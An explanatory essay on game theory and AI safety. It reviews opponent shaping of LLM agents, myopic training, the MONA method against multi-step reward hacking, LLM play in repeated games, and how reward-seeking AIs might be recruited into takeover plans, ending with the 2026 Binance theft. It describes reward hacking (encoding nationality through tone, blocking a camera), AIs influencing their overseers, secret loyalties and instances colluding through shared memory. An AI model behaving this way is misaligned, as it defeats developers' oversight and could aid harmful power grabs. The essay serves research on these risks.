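*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) reviews the main methods. In Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), introduced in 2018, an agent updating its behaviour takes into account how the change will affect the opponent's next update. Two LOLA agents playing each other arrived at tit-for-tat. But LOLA requires knowledge of the opponent's learning rule, relies on very noisy estimates, and accounts for only one update ahead.

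Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS) followed in 2022. It treats each episode of play as a single move in a larger game. The opponent updates between episodes, and an outer agent chooses how an inner agent will play the next one. The outer agent learns from payoffs over many episodes, so it can take a loss in one episode to influence what the opponent learns. M-FOS doesn't require access to the opponent's learning rule.

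Garcia Segura and colleagues adapt this idea to language models with a method called ShapeLLM. Both players start as copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model, and each move is a single token, such as C for cooperate. A trial consists of five episodes of 20 rounds each. The opponent retrains after every episode to increase its payoff per episode. The shaper retrains only at the end of the trial, to increase its payoff over all 100 rounds, so its training rewards it for steering the opponent's updates. Both players' prompts contain the rules and the previous round's moves, and the shaper's also contains a count of how often each outcome has occurred in the trial.

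After training, each pair played 100 games. In the baseline, both players were ordinary learners that retrained after every episode.

| Game | Each player in the baseline | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, shaper prefers cooperation | 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

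In the prisoner's dilemma, the ordinary learners always ended up cheating each other. The shaper got its opponent to keep cooperating while it cheated almost every time. During training, the shaper cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it steady for a while, which kept the opponent cooperating, and then let it decline. In chicken, where each player wants the other to give way, the baseline average of 2 came from one player always winning and the other always losing, whereas the shaper made sure it was the winner.

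These opponents did worse than the theorems guarantee for a no-regret learner. Always cheating in the prisoner's dilemma would have earned the opponent at least 1 per round whatever the shaper did, so a no-regret learner would average at least about 1 in a long game. In matching pennies, a zero-sum game, a no-regret learner's average loss shrinks to zero, but this opponent lost almost every round. The results therefore reflect both the shaper's skill and a weakness in how this model learned.

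Garcia Segura and colleagues tested other explanations for the shaper's advantage. They gave one of the ordinary learners a summary of past play, but this did not produce the effect, so the advantage doesn't come from the shaper's extra information alone. They also found that shapers succeeded against opponents that began by cooperating about 75, 50 or 25 per cent of the time, although they trained a new shaper for each opponent.

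The last two rows of the table show shaping that helps both sides. In the stag hunt, two hunters do best by going after a stag together, but each can catch a hare alone. Nine in ten baseline runs settled on hares, while every run with a shaper settled on stags. In the altered prisoner's dilemma, the researchers changed the shaper's payoffs so that mutual cooperation gave it the highest payoff. The opponent's payoffs stayed the same, so it could still gain in any single round by defecting, but every run ended in mutual cooperation.

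The experiments used one small model, which chose between two moves without reasoning in writing and could not talk to the other player. Garcia Segura and colleagues don't know whether larger models would be harder to shape or better at shaping others, or whether negotiation would strengthen the effect. The method works only on an opponent that keeps training on the interaction, so they see the main risk in models that continue to learn after deployment.

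## How a myopically trained AI differs from the short-run player of the theory

A theorist makes a player short-sighted by setting its discount factor, δ, to 0, but developers have no equivalent setting for an AI. They can choose to reward only immediate results, which shapes what the AI does in training but doesn't directly determine what it cares about afterwards. The resulting system may therefore differ from the short-run player of the theory.

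| | Short-run player in the theory | Myopically trained AI |
|---|---|---|
| What it values | A known payoff | Whatever goal the training happened to produce |
| Period it cares about | The current round | Uncertain, though training rewards only the present |
| What it remembers | The record of past play | The current conversation, plus any stored notes or later training |
| Beliefs | Correct in equilibrium, updated by Bayes' rule | Sometimes wrong, and slow to change |
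| Others like it | Each decides separately | Many copies run on the same weights |
| Rules | Always a best response | Possibly learned rules that ignore payoffs |

Even the length of a round is unclear. Developers often reward an AI agent for its results over an episode, a single attempt at a task that may take hundreds of steps. Such an agent can ignore everything after the episode and still plan within it. Suppose an episode consists of 20 purchases from the firm that supplies high quality 51 per cent of the time. Refusing premium in the first round lowers the customer's payoff in that round by 0.02. If her refusal changes the firm's policy, it brings her 0.72 in each of the other 19 rounds, so a customer trained on her total payoff could learn to refuse.

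### Myopic training and myopic cognition

Myopic training rewards each action only for its immediate result. Myopic cognition is decision-making that gives no weight to later consequences, however the system was trained. In *Open Problems with Myopia*, Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger point out that myopic training might produce myopic cognition but doesn't guarantee it. They also consider it unclear exactly what myopic cognition is. In *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith makes a similar distinction between the period that training pushes a model to optimize over and the period that the model's goals cover.

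A myopically trained AI can differ from the short-run player of the theory because training responds only to behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, recall an agent that earned its reward by collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Training on the current reward may likewise fail to distinguish a system that wants only that reward from one with long-term aims that collects it to avoid retraining.

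Knowing that a system is short-sighted also doesn't tell us what it wants. *Open Problems with Myopia* observes that any sequence of actions is consistent with some myopic goal. A system could care only about the present and still want, at every moment, to mislead its developers. In the product-choice game, the firm knows the customer's payoffs, so it can work out that providing high quality just over half the time is enough. If the customer were an AI whose goals nobody had established, the firm would have to find out how often is enough by trial and error.

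### How short-sighted training can produce long-term behaviour

Imitation is the simplest way for myopic training to produce behaviour that looks far-sighted. A system trained to imitate people gets credit only for matching what a person did next, so training doesn't reward it for matching badly now to make later matching easier. But people plan ahead, and a good imitator reproduces the steps of their plans. If the customers it learned from refuse to buy premium from a firm that supplies high quality 51 per cent of the time, it will refuse too, losing 0.02 each time, even if it places no value on later rounds.

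A system might also forgo immediate reward because of its copies. *Open Problems with Myopia* illustrates this with a button that gives an agent a reward of 1 in this episode and takes away 10 in the next. An agent that ignores the future should press the button. Xu and Hubinger want agents that reliably press it, because not pressing it represents deception in the example.

Suppose, though, that a copy of the agent faced the same button in the previous episode, and the agent treats its own choice as evidence of what the copy did. If q is the probability that both chose the same way, its expected rewards in the current episode are

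press: 1 − 10q

hold back: −10(1 − q)

The agent holds back when q is above 0.55, without ever considering the next episode. If copies always choose alike, holding back gives it 0 and pressing gives it −9. Decision theorists disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, since the agent can't change a choice the copy has already made.

Customers who reasoned this way might avoid the firm's minimal offer. If they were all copies of one system, each could treat her own refusal at 51 per cent as a refusal by everyone, and compare 2.25 with 1.53. The argument fails if she has seen the record of earlier purchases, as the reputation theorems usually assume, because she then learns nothing new about her predecessors from her own choice.

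An agent's uncertainty about which round it is in can have a similar effect. In another version of the example, once round 1,000 has passed, pressing the button takes 10 from every agent. An agent that thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance that round 1,000 has passed should not press the button if it expects the others to choose as it does. An AI that can't tell whether it is in training or in use faces a similar question.

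A commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* argues that current reinforcement learning discourages cooperation among copies, at least if training includes suitable situations, because it reinforces the individual actions that earn more. Selection among whole systems could have the opposite effect. If developers train many systems and keep those with the best totals over many episodes, a system that gives up reward in one episode to earn more in the next has an advantage.

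Xu and Hubinger suggest looking for a "dumb decision theory", under which an agent would always cheat its copies, never doubt which round it was in and never turn itself into a different kind of agent. Such an agent would be close to the theory's short-run player. The last requirement is the difficult one, because agents that consider only what their actions cause already cheat their copies but would often do better as agents that cooperate, which gives them a reason to change themselves.

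An immediate reward can also depend on predictions about the future. Suppose a rater immediately scores each business plan by how well she expects the company to do over five years. To score well, the system has to predict her forecast, and making its own five-year forecast may be the best way to do that. Carlsmith thinks that using short episodes to train long-term planning makes a model more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the episode.

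### MONA: foresight from an overseer

Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), a training method from Google DeepMind, deliberately uses an overseer's forecasts (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). It is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, where a system earns high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. An early step that looks harmless sets up a later step that earns the reward.

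Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest value of

reward now + expected rewards later

MONA replaces the second term:

reward now + overseer's approval

At each step of training, the agent takes an action, and an overseer, who may be a person or another model, judges how useful the action looks for the rest of the task without seeing how it turns out. The algorithm then adjusts the agent according to the immediate reward plus the overseer's approval. The next step's reward has no effect on this adjustment. The agent can learn to carry out a long plan, but only if each step makes sense to the overseer.

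In one experiment, an agent based on Gemini 1.5 Flash reviews loan applications in two steps. It first summarizes the application without giving the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the loan after reading only the summary. A separate model penalizes any reference to nationality in the summary.

Farquhar and his co-authors generated the data so that nationality always predicts the right decision, while comparing income with expenses predicts it only 70 per cent of the time. A right decision earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average reward without using nationality is 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4.

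With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent scored above 0.4, although its average penalty for mentioning nationality was below 0.002 out of a possible 1. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. In one pair of applications that differed only in nationality, the summary sounded more doubtful about the English applicant's finances than about the Welsh applicant's. When the researchers switched only the nationalities in the test data, the agent's score fell sharply.

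With MONA, the agent scored about 0.4, and switching nationalities made no difference. Both agents received the same rewards at each step, but under MONA the reward for a correct decision didn't reinforce how the agent had written the summary, so the agent gained nothing by hiding a clue in it.

In a second experiment, the agent should push one box into a hole on a small grid. A camera ends the episode when it detects the box going in, but an agent that first blocks the camera can push in two boxes and collect the reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the published results and adds a test with a less reliable overseer.

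| Training | Cheats | Does the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, overseer with exact foresight | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best overseer that learned from examples | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last agent avoided cheating mostly by failing at the task. It also trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so the result doesn't show that learned overseers are inadequate in general.

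MONA has drawbacks even when it works as planned. It doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step, such as writing code that looks up the expected test answers. It also keeps an agent from learning good strategies that the overseer can't recognize as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo, which experts first took for a blunder. They didn't recommend the method for the systems of 2025 but intended it for much more capable ones.

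### The overseer as the long-run player

Under MONA, the overseer acts as the long-run player, and the agent is a short-run player who is rewarded within the round. Suppose MONA trains the customer who faces the 51 per cent firm. An overseer who foresees the later gains from refusing premium can give her 0.03 in approval for refusing, which outweighs the 0.02 she loses. With a good overseer, a customer with a δ of 0 acts like a patient one. Farquhar and colleagues prove more generally that if the approval perfectly reflects each action's value for the rest of the task, an agent that looks only one step ahead behaves optimally over the whole task.

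So the method depends on the agent being easy to steer. The agent has no stake in the overseer's plan, and would just as readily follow the plan of anyone else who controlled the approval. If the firm persuaded the overseer that refusals achieve nothing, the 0.03 would disappear and the customer would go back to buying premium.

The agent itself may try to influence the overseer. Farquhar et al. show that MONA removes the agent's incentive to affect later rewards but not its incentive to affect the approval its current action receives, for instance by making a human rater too optimistic about what the action will achieve.

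Myopic training can also fail because of where the overseer gets its information. In a variation on the loan experiment, approval depended on whether a fixed copy of the model made the right decision when given the summary. The agent again learned to hint at nationality, because the hints improved the copy's decisions and so raised the agent's approval. The researchers warn that the same could happen with a prediction market. Traders who noticed the hints would correctly forecast a high score, and the overseer would unknowingly reward the agent for cheating. The researchers conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer and not on what it achieves.

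Control of the approval matters most during training. MONA could produce a system that has learned to do the kinds of things its overseer approved, without wanting approval. Offering the finished system a new reward might then have no effect. MONA could also produce a fitness-seeker, which wants to do well by the standard that training selects for and would be easier to tempt.

### How language models behave in repeated games

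Developers train today's language models partly on human writing and partly on rewards for completing tasks. A model's horizon in a game can depend on what the prompt says about it. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (April 2026), Yao, Chen and Zhang showed this with agents based on Gemini Pro. In one game, two agents choose how much to produce, and higher total output lowers the price for both. An agent that produces x earns x × (15 − total output). In the Nash equilibrium each produces 5 and earns 25, but if each produced 3.75, both would earn about 28.

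When the prompt told agents to consider only the current round, they played best responses and settled into the Nash equilibrium, as short-run players would. When it asked for the highest total over a given number of rounds, they recognized that the game was repeated but changed their actions slowly. When it didn't mention the number of rounds, they seemed to switch at random between short-sighted and long-term play, which made the outcome unstable. Yao and her co-authors give no figures for this last finding and say it depends heavily on the model.

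They also describe a production game in which both agents cut their output from 5 to 3.75 by the fifth round. When they then raised one agent's output to 5.625, the other agent responded with 5. Its best response would have been about 4.69, so it gave up a little of its own payoff to punish the first agent, which a short-run player would never do. In the last round of another run, with no future payoffs at stake, an agent went back to its best response.

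If the prompt can set a player's horizon, an opponent who can write part of the prompt may be able to change the horizon. If nobody specifies a horizon, the opponent can't be sure the player is short-sighted. The limits on how often customers respond wrongly apply only to short-sighted customers.

An unknown horizon doesn't always make play unstable. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) had seven models play a 15-round prisoner's dilemma without telling them when it would end. The models cooperated about 95 per cent of the time in the first two rounds and 90 per cent in the last five. An earlier version of the analysis showed a drop to 76 per cent, mostly because the software recorded one model's empty answers as cheating. This game was simpler than the production game, with only two moves, and the players could exchange messages.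 The models didn't behave like short-run players here either, since a short-run player would cheat to get the higher payoff in each round.

Some models cooperate even when the prompt indicates that the game is about to end. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on a range of games. These are three of the models' cooperation rates in ten-round games such as the prisoner's dilemma, where the prompt states the number of rounds.

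| Model | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99–100% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | under 3% | under 3% |

Only GPT-5 Nano plays like the short-run player. Gemini 3 Pro resembles the long-run player who cooperates until there is no reputation left to protect. Claude Opus 4.6 comes closer to a commitment type. It cooperated 93 per cent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5 per cent of the time after its opponent had cheated, much like tit-for-tat, and often kept this up when doing so no longer benefited it. Affonso can't rule out that Claude didn't reason backwards from the end of the game, and he ran only one trial of each pairing for the leading models. Cooperation rates vary so much between versions (from 50 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano) that they are weak evidence about models released since.

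Models also differ in how they respond to the chance that a game will end. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes tournaments that varied the chance of the game ending after each round. As that chance rose from 10 to 25 per cent, Gemini became less willing to cooperate again after its opponent had cheated it, while OpenAI's model became more forgiving, although it had less to gain from future rounds. At 75 per cent, Gemini always cheated.

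The wording of a prompt can change how a model plays even when the payoffs stay the same. Pechon-Elkins and Chun tested a bluffing game in which players with low numbers can claim to have higher ones. GPT-4o-mini bluffed on 8 per cent of its low numbers when the prompt told a story about the game, and on about two thirds when it gave only a formal description or the bare payoffs. Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed on about 59 per cent in all three versions. The prompts also differed in how clearly they showed the range of allowed claims, which may explain part of the change in GPT-4o-mini's bluffing.

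Learned rules could protect a short-sighted AI. The reputation theorems allow the long-run player to be a commitment type but assume that short-run players always play best responses. If customers were known to refuse premium unless quality was high at least 75 per cent of the time, for instance, each would earn 2.25 instead of 1.53. But an opponent that discovers a bad rule can exploit it repeatedly.

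### Memory and continued learning

An AI that starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones is like a short-run player who hasn't seen the earlier play. Within a conversation, it can see everything that has happened, so the theory may apply there if the AI is in fact myopic. Kang tested agents in this position by resetting their weights and prompts between games, so they could learn only within a game.

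The reputation results don't hold across separate conversations. If the customer starts every conversation with a 1 per cent belief that the firm is committed to high quality, any trust the firm earned in the last one is gone. The firm can't limit the number of wrong responses to six by behaving well, and it loses nothing later by behaving badly. Someone could put the firm's record in the prompt, but the customer would then depend on that person to report it fairly.

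The opponent, meanwhile, can remember earlier conversations. A trick that works in one conversation in 100 has a 63 per cent chance of working at least once in 100 independent attempts, and the failures don't make the AI more cautious. In the theory, later customers would know about the failed attempts.

An AI with a reliable memory comes closest to the single customer with a δ of 0. The limit on wrong responses applies to it if it is short-sighted, sees some chance that the firm is committed and updates its beliefs correctly. The last condition is doubtful for language models, because the open-weight models Sobotka and colleagues tested reacted too little to new evidence by the tenth round. The AI also lacks the record that the theorems assume if its memory stores only summaries or contains notes that the opponent has influenced.

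Memory could also end a myopically trained AI's short-sightedness. Redwood Research warns that long-term goals might spread from one instance of a system to others through persistent memory or shared context, and that such a goal might need to arise only once.

For an AI that keeps learning from its interactions, the results on no-regret learners are a better guide than the reputation theorems because they don't require accurate beliefs about the opponent. But they do require low regret, which the small language models that ShapeLLM exploited did not have. They also assume that the learner's payoffs never change. In the theory, a patient firm can influence what customers expect but not what they want, whereas continued training can change both an AI's expectations and its goals. If those goals come to include outcomes in later episodes, the AI has a reason to influence its own training, and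 its opponent then faces another long-run player.

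## Whether myopic AI systems are easily drawn into others' plans

In most of the examples so far, the patient player wanted something from the short-run player for its own sake, such as a purchase or a conviction. The patient player might also want help with a longer plan. Recruitment means getting an agent to carry out a step in someone else's long plan by making that step immediately attractive to the agent.

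In the earlier example, the larger supplier used a total discount of 4 to recruit the workshop to help put the local supplier out of business. The workshop ended the year 164 worse off.

### The price of a step

Suppose a plan has ten steps, one per round. Each step costs the agent 1 when it acts, and if it completes all ten, it later loses 50. The agent takes a step if

payment now > cost now + δᵏ × later loss

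where the later loss is whatever this step brings about, and k is the number of rounds until it arrives.

When δ is 0, the last term is zero, even if the agent knows the loss is coming. The agent does each step for slightly more than 1, so the recruiter gets the whole plan carried out for just over 10.

An agent with a δ close to 1 also does the first nine steps for just over 1 each, because those steps harm it only if the tenth follows. It wants more than 51 for the tenth, which brings the total to more than 60. It may be able to hold out for even more, since the recruiter has already paid for nine steps that are useless without the last one.

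Many agents would fall between these extremes. The table shows the total the recruiter has to exceed, depending on how long after the tenth step the loss arrives.

| Agent's δ | Loss after 1 round | Loss after 10 rounds | Loss after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 55 | 27.4 | 10.0 |
| 0.99 | 59.5 | 55.2 | 28.3 |
| 0.999 | 60.0 | 59.5 | 55.2 |

An agent with a discount factor δ of 0.9 is much harder to recruit than a myopic one if the loss comes soon, but barely harder if the loss comes 100 rounds later. A recruiter who can wait may therefore not need a fully myopic agent.

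If two actions give a myopic agent the same immediate reward, a recruiter may be able to sway its choice without offering any extra reward. Suppose a coding agent cares only about whether its program passes a set of tests, and two software packages would do equally well. If the recruiter controls one of them, a friendly sentence in its documentation could be enough to make the agent choose it. Ties like this may be common when developers score an AI on a simple pass or fail, because many different choices earn the same score.

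A patient agent demands a higher payment than a myopic one only if its refusal would stop the plan. Suppose the recruiter needs ten agents for one step each, a thousand are willing, and the plan will leave all thousand worse off by 50. Each agent loses 50 whether it joins or not, so even a patient one joins for just over 1. It is in the same position as the shopper who is too small to change a supermarket's policy. Copies of one system might all refuse if they treated their choices as linked, as in the example of the button.

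### What fitness-seekers want

Even if an agent would accept something small by its own standards, a recruiter must be able to supply it. Alex Mallen, who wrote Redwood Research's analysis of fitness-seeking AIs, argues that many of these systems want things that take very few resources to supply. Giving an AI a high reward may require little more than changing a number in a computer. He contrasts them with "classic schemers", whose goals require control over the whole world's resources, so a small offer wouldn't satisfy them.

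An earlier post, Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, describes three kinds of fitness-seeker. The last column below follows from what each one wants.

| Kind of fitness-seeker | What it wants | What a recruiter would have to offer |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-on-the-episode seeker | High reward for the current episode | A high score for this episode |
| Return-on-the-action seeker | Strong reinforcement of its current action | A high score credited to this one action |
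| Deployment influence-seeker | To go on shaping what the AI does in use | A lasting role after the recruiter takes over |

The influence-seeker is the least short-sighted of these, and satisfying it would probably take the largest concessions. Mallen notes that the concessions would be relatively large if it wants to do the most important work.

Mallen expects the recruiter to be a person or an AI trying to take power from the developers. It might even be another instance of the same system. If most instances want only reward for themselves, an occasional ambitious one could promise, for example through a shared memory, to reward them for their help. Mallen thinks the others would probably believe this promise as long as a takeover looked feasible, because the winner would give up so little by rewarding them afterwards. He expects the problem to be worst where the stakes are highest, since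 many different parties would then want to influence the AI's decision.

The small sacrifice involved doesn't fully explain why the winner would reward its helpers. Once it has power, it gains nothing from rewarding them, much as a firm with no later customers gains nothing from high quality. It would have a reason to do so if it still needed help from others who could see how it had treated the first group. Otherwise, the helpers have to rely on the chance that it is the kind of player that always keeps its promises. That chance can be small if the promised reward is large. A patient agent that gives up 1 now for a promised 1,000 needs only slightly more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of receiving it.

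Outside training, there may be no reward to offer. Mallen says it is unclear what a reward-seeker would then pursue, though it might act as if it could still be in training. If it did, a recruiter wouldn't need to control the reward, only to convince the AI that the step the recruiter wanted was the kind that scores well.

Developers can make offers too. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares an unsatisfied AI to a hungry dog, which is less inclined to help its trainer when other food is around.

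### Rewards from a distance

Mallen also considers recruiters who never contact the AI. Whoever ends up in power might spend a little on rewarding AIs whose past actions helped it. An AI that expects this could start helping now, even though no one has made it an offer. He calls this plausible but quite uncertain.

An AI that acts for this reason gives weight to the future. If the reward is R, the chance of receiving it is q, and it arrives k rounds from now, the AI accepts a present cost of c when

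δᵏ × q × R > c

Suppose R is 1,000, q is 1 per cent and c is 1. A very patient AI values the prospect at nearly 10, so it helps. An AI with a δ of 0.99 helps if the reward will arrive within 229 rounds, and one with a δ of 0 never helps, however large the reward. The fully myopic agent that did ten steps for just over 10 therefore can't be influenced in this way, and an AI that can be would also have taken the later loss of 50 into account.

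"Short-sighted" can describe either how few of its own actions an agent cares about or how soon its payoff has to arrive, and the two are easy to confuse. An AI might care only about the reward for its current action and still be willing to wait a year for it. Training could encourage this if developers give a provisional reward immediately and correct it later, when the decision's results provide a better guide to its quality. Training on the corrected rewards favours actions that look good in the end.

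In *Two concepts of an episode*, part of *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith counts a goal as "beyond episode" if it extends past the period to which the training updates are directly sensitive. By that standard, if an AI is trained on a year of corrections, the episode lasts at least a year. An AI that wanted only reward within the episode would then have a horizon of at least a year, long enough for many plans.

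There is one way in which a distant party might influence even an AI with a δ of 0. Redwood Research mentions a suggestion by Carlsmith that a myopic AI might believe it is in a simulation. A future AI that had already taken over would be running the simulation to reward behaviour that helps it. The reward would then come immediately. If the AI gives probability s to being in such a simulation, where helping earns r, and helping costs c otherwise, it helps when

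s × r > (1 − s) × c

If r is 10 and c is 1, this requires a probability of just over 9 per cent. But the AI could just as well imagine a simulation that rewards refusing to help, so the calculation depends on which simulators it thinks are more likely. The post classifies an AI that acts on this belief as a schemer, because it might behave like one even though it cares only about the present.

According to a 2026 argument, a secret loyalty might make an AI more open to remote influence. A secret loyalty is a disposition that someone covertly trains into a model to serve a particular party, such as a government or a rival company. To act on a broad loyalty, the model has to keep an absent party in mind, work out what that party would want, and do it while appearing to obey its present users. An AI needs the same skills to respond to a distant source of reward. An ordinary reward-seeker would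 have to think of this possibility itself, while a secretly loyal model already reasons this way and might extend the habit to other parties. Retraining the model to forget its original master could leave the habit in place.

The argument assumes a capable AI that cares about reward beyond the current episode, so it doesn't apply to a fully myopic one. It is also untested. Research has mostly studied narrow loyalties that appear only in particular circumstances, and nobody has yet demonstrated a broad loyalty.

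### An unreliable accomplice

A small immediate reward is enough to recruit a fully myopic agent, but the agent is hard to use in a long plan. If the recruiter gives the reward before the agent takes a step in the plan, the agent keeps it and doesn't act, because acting would leave it worse off. If the recruiter promises a reward in the next round, the agent ignores the promise. The reward has to come after the step but within the same round, so the recruiter must control something the agent wants at every step.

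How hard it is to recruit a myopic AI depends on what the AI treats as one round. If a reward-seeker treats each short task as its episode, the recruiter has to reward it for every task. If it treats a whole deployment as one episode, the recruiter can wait until the end to reward it. Mallen points out that developers might encourage the longer view by training an AI during deployment and rewarding each action for its contribution to the deployment's overall success.

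The agent can't make a binding promise either. It may agree in round 1 to do all ten steps, but in round 7 it will choose whatever has the highest payoff in that round. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance at each step that another action has a higher payoff, and that one missed step ruins the plan. A ten-step plan then succeeds about 60 per cent of the time, and a 100-step plan less than 1 per cent of the time. A patient agent that expected a large reward for finishing would turn down small offers along the way.

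A myopic agent won't keep a secret unless it is rewarded for its silence. Mallen expects that one reward-seeking instance of an AI would readily report another to gain reward for itself, and it should be equally willing to report a human recruiter. If a report earns 5, the recruiter has to offer more than 6 for each step, to make up for the 1 the agent loses by taking the step and the 5 it gives up by not reporting. Ten steps then require more than 60 in total, as much as with a patient agent. This assumes that the recruiter can check whether the agent has reported it before giving the reward. If the agent remembers what it did, the recruiter must keep rewarding its silence after the last step.

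This protection can fail if an AI forgets everything between conversations, because it then has nothing to report afterwards. It can also fail if ten instances each do one step, since none of them may see enough of the plan to recognize it. Instances may also be less selfish than the argument assumes. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* suggests that models may seek reward for every instance with the same weights, because the text they learn from usually treats a model as a single individual. Developers may strengthen this tendency when they train a model to have a consistent character. An instance that seeks reward for the others might protect them, and a recruiter could gain its help by offering to reward them later.

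Redwood Research takes little comfort from the idea that selfish AIs would find it hard to cooperate in a takeover, because it considers the arguments for that idea very fragile.

Threats work on patient agents but not on myopic ones, as in the product-choice game. Suppose a recruiter can credibly threaten to reduce the agent's payoff by 1 in each of the next 100 rounds. A patient agent would rather carry out the whole plan, which reduces its payoff by 60 in total, than lose nearly 100, so the recruiter doesn't have to pay it anything.

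### When the harm falls on someone else

In the example so far, the agent itself bears the loss of 50. But people who worry about an AI helping someone take power mostly worry about harm to others. When others bear the loss, how much the recruiter must offer depends less on the agent's patience.

| Agent | Price if the agent bears the loss | Price if others bear it |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic, objects to nothing | 10 | 10 |
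| Patient, cares only about itself | 60 | 10 |
| Patient, cares as much about others | 60 | 60 |
| Myopic, dislikes each step as much as losing 5 | 60 | 60 |

A patient agent that cares only about itself will harm others for as small a payment as a myopic one would. Foresight protects others only if the agent cares what happens to them. The last row shows that an agent with no foresight can require as large a payment as a patient agent that cares about others if it objects to the steps themselves, and that no payment is enough if it refuses to take them.

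An objection of this kind can concern only the present. An AI can follow the rule "never use a password that belongs to someone else" without predicting anything. Affonso found that Claude Opus 4.6 often kept cooperating in the last round of a game, even though cheating would have given it a higher payoff. This suggests that language models can have dispositions that don't depend on later rewards. But the stakes were small, and nobody was trying to talk the model out of cooperating.

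Present-tense rules cover only steps that look wrong when the AI takes them. Someone recruiting the AI into a harmful plan could divide the plan into steps that each look innocent, or search for a step that the rules' designers hadn't thought of. A broader rule against any step that the AI expects to help someone do harm would block more of these plans. But to follow that rule, the AI would have to forecast consequences and act on the forecast, so it would no longer be strictly myopic.

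A patient agent that cares about others has the same difficulty with innocent-looking steps, because it can't refuse to join a plan it doesn't know about.

In Mallen's argument, the danger therefore comes mainly from an AI that wants reward and doesn't object enough to what it has to do for it, rather than from short-sightedness. The AI's horizon mostly determines how a recruiter has to reward it, since a myopic reward-seeker needs the reward immediately and a far-sighted one will accept a promise.

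### What researchers have tested

The definition of an agent with a δ of 0 determines what it takes to recruit one, but no experiment has established that any language model is such an agent. Mallen calls his analysis inherently speculative. He wants researchers to study, among other questions, whether reward-seeking models consider who will be in a position to reward them.

The closest evidence is about how models respond to their beliefs about graders. Højmark and colleagues trained models on invented documents about what graders and other authorities prefer, then checked whose preferences the models followed. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* explains that they count a model as reward-seeking if its behaviour changes with its beliefs about what graders want. They found that training a model on tasks where it can cheat for reward may make it more reward-seeking.

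The follow-up piece also considers whether models try to please graders because they want approval for its own sake or because approval helps them reach some further goal. The researchers think the first describes current models better, but their results are consistent with both, and they don't yet know how to measure the second. A model that wants approval for its own sake might follow anyone it took to be its grader, which would make it easy to recruit by deception. This is an inference from the study, which was about beliefs and did not test how models respond to bribes.

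Models respond to payments described to them, as the bluffing agent in Arghal and colleagues' experiments did. But no outsider asked that agent to work against its developers.

Several claims on both sides therefore remain untested. Researchers have not shown whether a reward-seeking model would accept an outsider's offer to help disempower its developers, act on the hope of a reward nobody had promised, or report a recruiter for a small reward. The ShapeLLM experiments don't settle these questions, because the shaper influenced its opponent's training and never made it an offer.

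### The Binance theft

A large theft in October 2026 shows how a patient attacker can combine people and AI in a long plan. Hackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) gives the company's account of how they did it. (The figure in the title is in Singapore dollars.)

The hackers began preparing in June, when an employee downloaded software they had tampered with. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the hackers had learned who worked on the systems that hold customers' funds. In September, another engineer interviewed for a job at a company that didn't exist and downloaded malicious code. On 20 October, the hackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control of two more engineers' machines. They carried out the theft nine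 days later. The FBI has blamed a North Korean group, but North Korea denies the accusation.

Accounts differ on how much AI mattered to the hack. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, gives it a central role. "Vibe coding" means letting an AI write most of one's code. The employee in June had been trying to install a popular tool for this, but the tool was only the bait, and other popular software might have worked as well. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) quotes the exchange's founder, Changpeng Zhao, as saying that AI makes hacking "so much easier". Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, written the day before the company published its findings, expected AI to make such attacks much more powerful soon.

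Ori Segal, the head of a security company, takes a narrower view in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. He says the hack was new only in that the victim had an AI tool for the hackers to use, and that no other step needed AI. The published timeline supports him on most steps, which were familiar tricks, but it doesn't show how much the tool contributed on 20 October. The hackers might have reached the other two computers without it.

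It also doesn't show that anyone recruited the tool in the sense used here. AsiaOne's report doesn't explain whether the hackers tricked it, gave it ordinary instructions or used the access it already had. Any of these could happen with a far-sighted AI as well as a short-sighted one.

The engineer who went to the interview fits the definition of recruitment better. The hackers got the engineer to do one step of their plan by making it look like a way to get a new job. Looking for a job is hardly short-sighted, and patience didn't help because the engineer didn't know about the plan.

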